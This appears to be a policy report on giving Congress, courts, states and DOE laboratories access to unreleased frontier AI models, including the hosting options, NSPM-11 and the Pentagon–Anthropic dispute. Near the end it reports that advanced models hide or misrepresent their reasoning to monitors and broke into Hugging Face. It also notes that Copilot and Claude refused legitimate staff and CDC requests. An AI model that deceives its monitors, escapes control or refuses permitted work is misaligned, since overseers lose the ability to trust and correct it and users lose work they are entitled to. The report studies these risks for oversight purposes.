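The Senate has approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and each employee can get a free licence for either ChatGPT or Gemini, according to FedScoop. But senators and their staff may not use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI rules (McDaniel, *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, 2026). The Senate bars agents such as Claude Code because they could access internal drives and email on their own (Chen, *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*, 2026).

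The House is more permissive. It also allows Claude, and it bought 6,000 Copilot licences, of which staff use about half, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). People familiar with House operations told the newspaper that the House moved quickly partly to keep pace with the executive branch. However, Copilot won't write criticism of parties or politicians, which is a problem for staff whose job includes investigating an administration. Both chambers also limit what staff may type into a chatbot. The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* describes a House policy that generally allows AI only for matters without sensitive information, and evidence about a plot would nearly always be sensitive.

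The Senate's ban on agents makes sense for an ordinary office, since an agent that can read a senator's email can also leak it. A committee could avoid most of the danger by running agents on separate computers that hold no Senate data. For now, some lawmakers learn about the strongest models from demonstrations. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) relays a report that one demonstration scared a prominent House Republican. Whoever gives a demonstration chooses what to show, so a lawmaker would probably learn more from staff who had used the model for a month.

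Congress also knows little about how the executive branch manages access to models. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by the Office of Senator Schiff, five senators asked the administration on August 3, 2026 which agencies and officials decide on access, and what the NSA, CISA and CAISI each do. One of the five was Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. The next day, the White House showed its draft framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), so lab insiders could read rules that senators were still asking about.

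Congress could have a small office with cleared staff run searches for both parties, which would carry a much lower risk of theft than giving an unreleased model to all 535 members. The GAO could check whether agencies use the models lawfully and fix the problems they find, and the Congressional Research Service could answer members' questions about what the models can do. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends giving the GAO more capacity to audit AI in national security. It also suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, a research body that Congress closed in 1995.

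Such an office would need accounts and logs that the executive can't read, even if a Department of Energy laboratory supplied the computers. Otherwise executive officials could learn what the opposition was investigating from the questions it asked. The lab that built the model shouldn't be able to read those accounts and logs either.

### Courts, inspectors general and states

Judges could use a frontier model to test technical claims. If officials asked for a longer halt to a company's use of a model, as ARI's emergency plan allows, the company might say that stopping would damage other systems, and a judge would have little time to check. But courts act only on cases that someone brings, and neither June document gives them access to unreleased models. It would also be unfair for a judge to consult a model privately, because the parties couldn't challenge its answer. A court-appointed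 expert could use the model instead and show both sides the results.

Inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside agencies, could check staff's requests to a model against their official duties. They might catch an NSA employee searching for flaws without reporting them. But each normally covers just one department, and the president can remove most of them. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

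State governments run systems that lab insiders might attack, and their attorneys general can investigate a company without the president's permission. But under Executive Order 14409, states would get covered models through CISA, and few have staff cleared to see classified findings. States probably need a supervised service for searching their own networks more than a copy of every new model. Such a service would help them defend against lab insiders but leave them dependent on the federal executive branch.

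### Would officials become the new insiders?

If only the executive branch gains access, exclusive control may pass from company leaders to officials. That could happen for up to 30 days at a time if the government's review limits company staff's access to a submitted model, as Fortune reported. During that time, officials might be able to use the model more freely than its developers.

The executive has also gained influence over who else gets access. In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this formalised government approval of public releases. RUSI's commentary warns that treating models as a security matter weakens the usual expectations of debate, disclosure and oversight.

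Giving both the executive branch and lab insiders access to a model is still safer than giving it to insiders alone, because each group can watch the other. The danger grows if the two cooperate or if officials, who also have police and soldiers, shut the company's staff out. Forethought imagines a popular president who replaces human staff throughout the executive branch with AI systems ordered to put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. AI systems that simply obeyed would remove the protection people provide when they refuse orders, as some South Korean commanders did during a constitutional crisis in 2024.

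Giving the models to several branches of government is the most direct protection against a plot by the president. To use invented figures, suppose three executive agencies each have an independent 40% chance of noticing a plot by lab insiders. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Adding a fourth such agency raises it to 87%, while adding a congressional office with a 20% chance raises it only to 83%. But if the president is the plotter and can silence the agencies, all four might provide almost no protection, while the congressional office would still have its 20% chance. Some agency staff would surely object or leak, but a weaker body in another branch can still be a better addition than a strong agency under the same president.

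This reply is weaker when the president's party controls Congress and doesn't want to investigate. Legislators could also use a strategy model to win their own elections. Giving all parties access would limit any one party's advantage, but incumbents could still use the model against challengers. Each new group of users also creates another way for secrets to leak.

Forethought's *Policy ideas* would also have agencies keep comprehensive logs of their AI use as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or a court like the one that secretly reviews intelligence surveillance. This could be practical even on a large scale. If 500,000 people each use a model once a day and the software wrongly flags one session in 10,000, reviewers get 50 false alarms a day. With ten sessions each, they get 500 and would need a sizeable staff or more help from AI.

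But a log is useful only if reviewers receive it intact. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid the AI company to retain data, so an agency that misused a model might hold the only record. The GAO or a court could keep a copy that the agency can't alter, although intelligence agencies would resist sending classified work to either. Forethought therefore also wants better legal protection for national security staff who report abuses to Congress.

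Independent reviewers could examine the logs and how officials choose models. The senators asked whether outside experts could take part in the benchmarking. But the executive branch grants most security clearances and can withdraw them from reviewers it dislikes. Members of Congress and federal judges can see classified material without a clearance because of the office they hold, but their staff still need clearances.

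Rules on government use could forbid the worst abuses. Forethought wants government AI to obey the law, serve only the official purposes of the agency that uses it, and never serve a party or a politician's private interests. Trump's memo NSPM-11 has some similar rules. It forbids national security agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US civil liberties group, calls the memo's promises on rights "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

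The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that the memo also revoked some of President Biden's restrictions. Another president could revoke Trump's just as easily. Congress could make the rules harder to remove by adding them to its annual defence and intelligence bills. Someone would still have to interpret the rules in unclear cases. Forethought warns against training AI systems to defer completely to an appointed committee, because the committee could then use them to seize power itself.

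## Could the Department of Energy's national laboratories host the models?

The US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories are an obvious candidate to run new models for the public bodies that get the right to use them. They have some of the world's fastest computers and thousands of staff with security clearances, and they have guarded nuclear secrets since the 1940s. Los Alamos, one of the laboratories, put an OpenAI model on one of its own machines in 2025. But that model was already available to the public, and there is no public evidence that any national laboratory has hosted a model that was still internal to its developer.

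### How the laboratories work

The government owns the laboratories, sets their goals and pays for them, but contractors, mostly universities, companies and nonprofits, run all but one. For example, a joint venture of the University of California, Texas A&M University and the research nonprofit Battelle runs Los Alamos. Its scientists are the contractor's employees, not civil servants, so the laboratory can pay more than federal salary scales allow, and most staff stay when the administration changes.

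Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia do the scientific work on the nuclear arsenal for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the department. Many of their staff have clearances for Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets, and work on networks cut off from the internet. That experience is relevant because a spy can copy a model's weights, like a bomb design, without removing anything. The physicist Klaus Fuchs did pass bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, but few civilian organisations have had as much practice at protecting secrets of this kind.

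### Three ways to host a model

"Hosting" can mean several things, and they give the government very different amounts of control.

The least demanding option is a service that the AI company runs in its own data centre or on machines it manages for a laboratory. Officials send requests and get answers, much as the company's other customers do.

A second possibility is a sealed copy, in which the company encrypts the weights and delivers them to a government computer. The computer's chips decrypt the weights inside a protected area after proving that they are running approved software. Laboratory staff can then use the model but can't read or copy the weights. The seal works well against ordinary employees and many thieves, but it would be less reliable against a determined government, which has the machines in its own building and could try to break the protection.

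Finally, the company could hand over the weights themselves, with no seal.

| | Company-run service | Sealed copy | Full possession of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can update the model? | The company | The company supplies updates, the laboratory installs them | The government can retrain it, but only the company can supply its successor |
| Who can inspect the weights? | The company | The company, and officials if it agrees | The government and the company |
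| Who can copy them? | The company | The company | The government and the company |
| Who can switch the model off? | The company | The government, and the company if the key expires | The government |

If the key to a sealed copy expires every month, the company can end the service by not renewing it, even though the government owns the machines. In NSPM-11, Trump told national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum doesn't mention sealed copies, but a key that the company must renew would seem to break the rule, while a permanent key would satisfy it.

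Full possession of the weights gives officials the most independence. They could look for signs of a secret loyalty, adapt the model to classified work, and move it to another agency in an emergency. Full possession also raises the risk of theft, and companies would resist it most. A sealed copy with a permanent key gives officials most of what they need to repair networks, since they can do that without seeing the weights.

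### The Venado agreement

Los Alamos is the best precedent. On January 30, 2025, OpenAI agreed to put "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, with Microsoft's help. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) says that researchers from all three nuclear weapons laboratories would share the model. The plans covered basic science, disease, cybersecurity, the power grid and nuclear security. Proposed uses in nuclear work would undergo selective review, and OpenAI researchers with clearances would advise on safety.

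The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the machine was running o3 for national security research, such as studies of how plutonium ages. The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer of this kind.

The announcements don't specify who held the key or whether laboratory staff could inspect the weights. Requests from a classified network can't reach OpenAI's data centres, so a copy of the weights must have been on government premises in some form. The Venado arrangement was therefore closer to a sealed copy or full possession than to a company-run service.

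It was not early access, though, because the laboratory's announcement came four months after o3's public release and eight months after OpenAI first announced the model. OpenAI had by then released GPT-5, on August 7, so the scientists at Los Alamos were using a model that it had already replaced for everyone else.

When the two sides announced the agreement in January, o3 was still internal, and the phrase "another o-series model" was broad enough to cover it. So OpenAI could have delivered o3 to Los Alamos before the public release. Nothing suggests that it did, although neither side would necessarily announce classified work. It is also unclear which model Venado runs now.

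### Anthropic and the NNSA

Anthropic's work with the NNSA has mostly concerned safeguards. By August 2025 the two had spent over a year looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). They had also built a classifier, a program that flags conversations likely to help someone misuse nuclear knowledge. It was 96% accurate in tests, and Anthropic had begun using it on some of Claude's traffic. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes plans to share the approach with other developers. The project used the government's nuclear expertise to make a company's product safer, but it did not give officials a new model for their own work.

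That December, Anthropic announced a wider, multi-year partnership with the department covering energy, biology and scientific productivity. It could affect work at all 17 laboratories, according to Anthropic's *Working with the US Department of Energy to unlock the next era* (2025).

Politics interrupted it within three months. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the department began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of Claude when Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The order would also have covered a copy of Claude on a laboratory's own computer, because Trump banned agencies from using the technology wherever it ran. But the laboratory would still have had the copy, and officials could have resumed using it as soon as the president changed his mind, without negotiating with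 Anthropic first.

### The Genesis Mission and its machines

Since November 2025 most of the laboratories' AI work has come under the Genesis Mission, a programme that Trump created by executive order to speed up science with AI. Its goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. On the programme's first anniversary, the Department of Energy reported 297 research projects at 369 institutions and 20 participating federal agencies. One project will simulate up to a billion situations on the electricity grid in 24 hours. Another will apply AI to designing, licensing and running nuclear plants.

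The leading AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have all signed agreements with the Department of Energy, according to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 partners promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October 2026, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic also contributed, so it was evidently working with the department again.

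These contributions may not turn the laboratories into hosts, because customers usually spend computing credits on the supplier's own machines. Microsoft, for example, promised $60 million, including $40 million for Azure cloud credits and AI over three years (Burt 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). A laboratory that uses models through such credits is a customer of the AI companies and can lose access like any other customer.

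The department is also getting machines of its own:

| Machine | Site | AI chips | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper | On a classified network since 2025 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X | Running since November |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Planned |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Announced in October 2025 |
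| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Announced in October 2025 |

Lux is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the department (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). The department had it running in less than a year, which shows that the government can add capacity in less time than a new building takes. Its uses range from nuclear fusion to weather prediction (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). The department called Lux the first Genesis supercomputer, which suggests that neither Argonne machine was in service for the programme yet.

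In June 2026, the NNSA also opened a cloud service, built with Amazon, for information up to the level of Secret/Restricted Data (NNSA 2026). It was the first cloud authorized to handle such data across the whole agency, and it will run the NNSA's first Genesis projects. Anthropic already runs Claude largely on Amazon's chips, so its engineers might find this cloud easier to use than a supercomputer designed for other work. But Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it would be a less independent host than a laboratory.

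No public document describes any of these machines, or the cloud, as a place for models that companies have not yet released.

### Are the computers suitable?

Scientists typically use a supercomputer by submitting a job, such as a reactor simulation, and waiting their turn. The job may then occupy thousands of chips for hours. Officials who use AI agents instead need a service that responds at once, all day, to small requests from many people. A laboratory can set aside part of a machine for this, but the scientists who were going to use that part will object.

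A supercomputer's ranking is a poor guide to how well it would run an AI model. Lux entered the TOP500, the standard list of the fastest supercomputers, at number 14. The list ranks machines by how quickly they solve a huge set of equations with high-precision arithmetic. Running an AI model takes less precision and depends heavily on how much data the chips can hold and how fast they can read it.

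The computers would also need to be large enough. In OpenAI's 88-hour effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, the agents wrote about 410,000 tokens a second. Matching that on Venado would require 160 tokens a second from each of its 2,560 chips. That may be possible, depending on the size of the model, but it would take the whole machine and leave no capacity for plutonium work. At the same rate per chip, the job would occupy less than 3% of Solstice. The computers of 2025 could therefore have served a few hundred specialists, while those planned for Argonne could support a large government programme if the department chose to use them for one.

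### Keeping the copy up to date

A hosted model starts to age on the day it arrives. Suppose a laboratory gets a company's newest internal model every R months and takes I months to install and approve it. Officials start using each copy when it is I months old, and give it up when it is I + R months old. If the company improves its models steadily, officials are on average

I + R/2

months behind the company's staff. With an update every six months and one month for installation, the average is four months and the worst case is seven. That is worse than the two months by which the public trailed Anthropic's staff in 2026, so officials would often do better with an ordinary subscription. To average less than two months behind, the laboratory would need updates more often than every two months.

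Setting up o3 on Venado took far longer, with seven months between the announcement of the agreement and the announcement that the model was running. But the laboratory spent much of that time moving the machine to a new network, which it only has to do once.

The protections in NSPM-11 could slow updates. If every material change needs the government's approval, a company can't quietly weaken the model, but improvements also have to wait for approval. While the laboratory checks a new model, it could keep the old one running and let a small team try the new one on unimportant code. Some agencies could also use the company's own service for unclassified work, to get each model sooner, and keep the hosted copy for classified work.

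### A science department among the police

The Department of Energy funds research, maintains nuclear weapons and runs energy programmes. It doesn't investigate AI companies, and the published aims of the Genesis Mission don't include doing so. A few of the mission's challenges concern national security, such as detecting biological threats and designing weapons faster, but none concerns insiders at AI companies. The department also has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, which have promised it billions of dollars' worth of tools and computing.

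The laboratories could run the model and let other agencies use it over secure networks, so they wouldn't have to do the investigating themselves. The NSA would search classified systems for flaws, the FBI would trace break-ins, and laboratory staff would keep the machines working. There is a precedent in nuclear forensics, where laboratory scientists analyse material for the FBI and its agents run the criminal investigation.

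Trump ordered some of the groundwork in NSPM-11. He told the secretary of energy to develop national security uses of AI with other agencies through the Genesis Mission. He also told the intelligence, defence and energy leaders and the NSA director to set up exchanges for data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves" (enclaves are separately secured parts of government networks). A laboratory could put a sealed copy of a model on such an exchange once, and every connected agency could use it.

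The exchanges would suit the NSA better than CISA or the Treasury, which do much of their defensive work on unclassified systems. Hospitals and water companies could not use them. The NNSA's new cloud is similarly limited because it connects the agency's own laboratories, plants and sites. Serving civilian defenders would require a second copy of the model on an unclassified machine, with weaker protection against theft.

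Shared hosting also creates a privacy problem between agencies. If laboratory administrators can read requests, they may learn which company the FBI is investigating or which security flaws the NSA has chosen not to report. Each agency would need its own encrypted storage and logs. The laboratory would also need to agree in advance whose work comes first when the machine is busy, because a weapons laboratory will otherwise tend to favour weapons research.

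Shared hosting still has a clear advantage over giving each agency its own copy. One or two well-guarded sites are easier to protect than ten, and the government has to adapt and approve each new model only once. The main drawback is that a fault or a political order at a single laboratory could cut off every agency at once.

### Would a publicly built model be better?

The government could avoid depending on the companies' models by building its own. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) launched an initiative to build AI models for science and publish their weights. The department is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with Arcee, a US company that makes open models. Argonne hosts a website where the department invites universities, companies and laboratories to contribute data, tests and expertise. Reviewers check, among other things, whether a contribution is scientifically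 useful and whether the contributor has the right to share it.

Such a model has advantages as a check on insiders because no company could withdraw it, and Congress, the courts and state governments could run it without asking the executive branch. If the department also keeps good records of the training data, auditors could search them for signs of a secret loyalty.

The weakness of Genesis-Science-1 is its capability. Arcee's largest earlier model has 400 billion weights and uses only some of them for each token, and the initiative is aimed at scientific work rather than hacking or strategy. The leading open models are months behind closed ones in cyber abilities. To match the models insiders use, Genesis-Science-1 would have to overtake the leading open models and then the companies' public models.

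A more ambitious plan would have the government train a frontier model itself. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argues for publicly owned computing, data and models, partly because a contractor might withhold a vital service when its leaders disagree with the government. It adds that if a model turns out to be dangerous, accountable public employees should be the first to find out. A government with its own developers could also judge companies' products more accurately.

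Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, thinks the plan is unrealistic. The best AI researchers are extremely expensive, and Lockwood thinks a sense of mission won't persuade them to work for much less. Lockwood also points out that the Department of Energy's supercomputers already depend heavily on contractors, and credits their success to partnership with industry. On this view, the government would spend a great deal of money to build something worse than what it could buy.

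Lockwood is probably right about the cost. The White House counted more than $5 billion in federal commitments to expand the Genesis Mission, according to Burt. Anthropic's contract for SpaceX's computers alone would use up that much in four months. But Lockwood also doubted that a major technology company would ever withhold critical services over a political difference, and events since have made his view less certain. The government ended its relationship with Anthropic, but the dispute showed that a company may hold to its terms even when doing so harms it considerably.

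Another problem would remain even with more money. A public model that matched the insiders' would have the same dangerous hacking abilities, so the government could hardly publish its weights. If it kept the weights secret, the officials and contractors who built the model would become the new insiders.

Hosting the companies' models is therefore the more practical way to get frontier abilities, if the copies arrive early and often. A weaker public model could still help, for example by searching the stronger models' usage logs. A congressional committee or a judge would have more reason to trust it than to trust a model from the company under suspicion, because anyone could examine how the department trained it.

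## What legal terms and precedents could turn access into a guarantee?

A national laboratory can host a company's newest model only if the company provides it, and no US law clearly requires that. A guarantee would probably need a new statute, along with contracts that settle in advance how agencies may use a model and what happens if its developer refuses to supply it. When the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over permitted uses in early 2026, the Pentagon responded by removing Claude from its systems. Older arrangements let the government have its orders for a product filled first, use a patented invention without permission, or use commercial airliners in an emergency. None of them fits a model that a company built with its own money and has never sold.

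### Terms of a working guarantee

The table gives one possible set of terms. It assumes that Congress creates the right by statute and that a contract with each company supplies the details.

| Term | Possible rule | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Access begins when anyone at the company can give the model a task | Insiders get a head start |
| Permitted uses | A list in the statute, which neither side can change alone | Each new use sets off a new dispute |
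| Safeguards | Officials get the least restricted version that staff use | The model refuses security work |
| Logs | The agency keeps them, and an auditor outside the executive branch holds a copy | Officials misuse the model unseen |
| Confidentiality | Officials protect trade secrets but may report dangers to Congress and the courts | Secrets leak to rivals, or officials can't warn anyone |
| Price | A formula based on running costs | The company sets a price that nobody can pay |
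| Shortages | Agencies keep a fixed share of the computing power that staff use | The lab's own research comes first |
| Updates | Each new model arrives when staff get it, and the old one stays available | Officials fall behind, or lose a system they rely on |
| Refusal | Staff must stop using the model until officials get it | The company gains by delaying |

Officials and companies will argue most about permitted uses. The right of access would be easier to defend if Congress limited it to uses that help restrain insiders, such as defending networks, checking a company's claims and investigating suspects under a warrant. Agencies could still negotiate access for weapons or intelligence work, but a dispute over those uses would not interrupt the guaranteed ones. The boundary would sometimes be unclear, because an agency that finds a way into its own network has also learned how to break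 into similar networks abroad, and a search for rogue lab staff involves watching some Americans.

Ordinary safeguards can get in the way of legitimate government work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. A company can switch off filters for a single customer, but removing refusals trained into the weights requires a different version of the model. Early access makes it easier to supply that version, because developers do much of the refusal training shortly before release.

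The company may be unable to tell how officials use its model. Anthropic could not read the prompts that the Pentagon gave Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users. Monitoring software recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the software could not block anything. This secrecy makes sense if officials are investigating the company, but then someone else has to check the officials.

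Congress can't count on the company to report misuse either. On November 20, 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged, according to Crowell & Moring. A statute could require the auditor to send its findings directly to Congress, though a president might still claim executive privilege over some of them.

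An internal model that nobody has bought has no market price, but the parties could set one based on the company's latest public model. Suppose the public model costs the company $4 per million tokens to run and sells for $20, while the internal model costs $8 to run. Keeping the same ratio of price to running cost gives a price of $40. An auditor would have to check the running costs, because a company that wanted few government users could exaggerate them to raise the price.

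### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon worked within these limits for some time. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

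The two sides began to disagree that autumn while negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The Pentagon replied that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

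On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the label treats a company as a danger to national security and the Act would treat it as essential. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and on March 3 Hegseth formally applied the label.

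The order cut off agencies that had no part in the dispute over weapons and surveillance. The General Services Administration immediately suspended Anthropic's models on a platform it runs for other agencies, and the Treasury, which helps protect banks, lost access to a frontier model within about a week. Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept negotiating. On March 4, its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

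Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of them in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law before her covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising them. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

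On September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority read the 2018 procurement law at issue as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to do its job, whatever the motive. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress meant the law to cover deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces the limits in its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

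Henderson's worry is reasonable, because part of the majority's reasoning could apply to any supplier. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description fits every frontier model, whereas Anthropic's insistence on two limits set it apart.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse,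 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear it, because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Both cases were about whether the government could exclude a supplier, which is almost the opposite of guaranteed use. Neither court decided whether the government could force Anthropic to supply a model. The label is a strong threat against a company that wants government business, but an agency that applies it loses access to the model.

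The America First Policy Institute, which wants agencies to get undisclosed models early, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a fellow at the institute, argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). The institute would presumably want early access without such a veto. Companies would be more reluctant to agree to early access on those terms, which is another reason to guarantee a short list of defensive uses first.

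Litigation is also too slow to secure a model while it is new. The D.C. Circuit agreed to hear Anthropic's March 9 petition quickly but still took 200 days to rule, more than three times the two-month lead Anthropic's staff had over the public. An agency that had to win such a case before receiving a model would probably get one that staff had already replaced.

A guarantee should therefore keep the service running during any dispute. If a company withholds a model altogether, the most fitting penalty is to make its staff stop using the model until officials have it. That would remove the insiders' advantage at once and give the company a reason to settle quickly. Enforcing the penalty would require someone inside the company, such as the permanent examiners that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, to confirm that staff had stopped.

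### Can a hosted service meet NSPM-11's rule?

Trump signed NSPM-11 three months after the label. It responds to the same dispute by barring companies from disabling or degrading agencies' AI systems, or materially changing them without approval. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company "possesses the capability" to do any of these things. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, sums this up as a ban on "kill switches".

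The models that Anthropic supplied for Pentagon systems seem to have met this standard already. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude can't be patched like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each replacement before approving it for use.

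A literal reading of the standard rules out a service on the company's own computers, because the company could still switch the model off even if a contract forbade it. Moving the model to a cloud provider's data centre would shift that ability to another company. But Trump listed contractual clauses as one way to comply, which suggests that a binding promise may be enough. Officials will probably accept promises for much of their work, because a literal reading would also rule out many of the commercial cloud services that agencies use.

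A hosted service could come closer to the literal standard in several ways. The company could run the agency's model on separate machines that its own staff cannot log in to, and keep each version fixed until officials approve the next. It could also leave a backup copy with a national laboratory, which would run it if the service stopped. The laboratory would need enough spare chips to take over the most urgent work.

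None of these arrangements guarantees access to the next model. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no kill switch, and the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The judges wrote that the Pentagon can't rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber". To guarantee continuing access, the contract has to cover successor models as well as the one in use.

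If a company repeatedly refuses, NSPM-11 has agencies end its contracts. This is a poor remedy because the agency punishes the company by giving up its models, as the Pentagon did in March. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example for testing or urgent operations, which could keep a valuable model in service during a dispute. They must report each exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

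### Models that developers think are unsafe

A guarantee could also require a company to hand over a model that its own staff don't trust. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI already have doubts about their companies' strongest models, which Mills reports have been difficult or even impossible to control in some internal tests. Sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to monitors. Unreleased models also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some staff think the companies can fix these problems, while others want them to stop training new models.

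People at the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they do, guaranteed government use would matter more, because agencies could not wait for the release. Guaranteed use would also be more dangerous. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the same is true of giving the NSA a copy.

Whether officials should get to use a model that a company holds back as dangerous depends on the kind of danger. The company may fear that criminals would use the model to hack banks, even though it does what its users ask. That is little reason to keep it from cleared officials who want to find the banks' flaws first. But if the model deceives its users or tries to escape their control, officials are no better able than lab staff to use it safely, and may be less able.

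The fairest rule is probably that officials get a model at the same time as lab staff, after the same safety review. If the company clears a model for its programmers on March 1, agencies get it that day. If staff may use it only on isolated machines, the same restriction applies to officials. A company that considers a model too dangerous for anyone to use could withhold it from the government only if it also withheld it from its own staff.

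The equal-treatment rule makes it harder to use safety as an excuse for withholding a model from the government. If a company could withhold any model it called unsafe, an executive who wanted exclusive access could call a model unsafe and keep using it. Under the equal-treatment rule, the executive would lose access too. The rule also encourages companies to review models before their staff start using them, since a company that skipped the review would have to give agencies an unreviewed model. The small review team would still have the model first, so the review would have to be short.

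The same review may not be enough for every government use. A lab might approve a model for staff use because a second system monitors everything the model does and can stop it. Claude Gov lacked this protection because its monitoring could only record scores. A model that was safe enough at the lab could therefore be unsafe on a government network, especially one that controls weapons or holds intelligence files.

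Officials could start by using the model on copies of government code on isolated machines, under monitoring as strict as the lab's. Finding flaws in code seldom requires a live connection, so they would get much of the defensive benefit on the first day. The agency would need to run a second review before connecting the model to working systems. The voluntary framework largely avoids these questions because, according to Fortune, officials asked for models close to launch, when developers have finished more of their safety work.

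### The Defense Production Act

President Truman signed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to secure supplies for the Korean War. Since Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, it has become the main precedent in the debate over whether the government can compel access to a model. The other precedents below are analogies, useful mainly as examples of how to handle payment and standby capacity.

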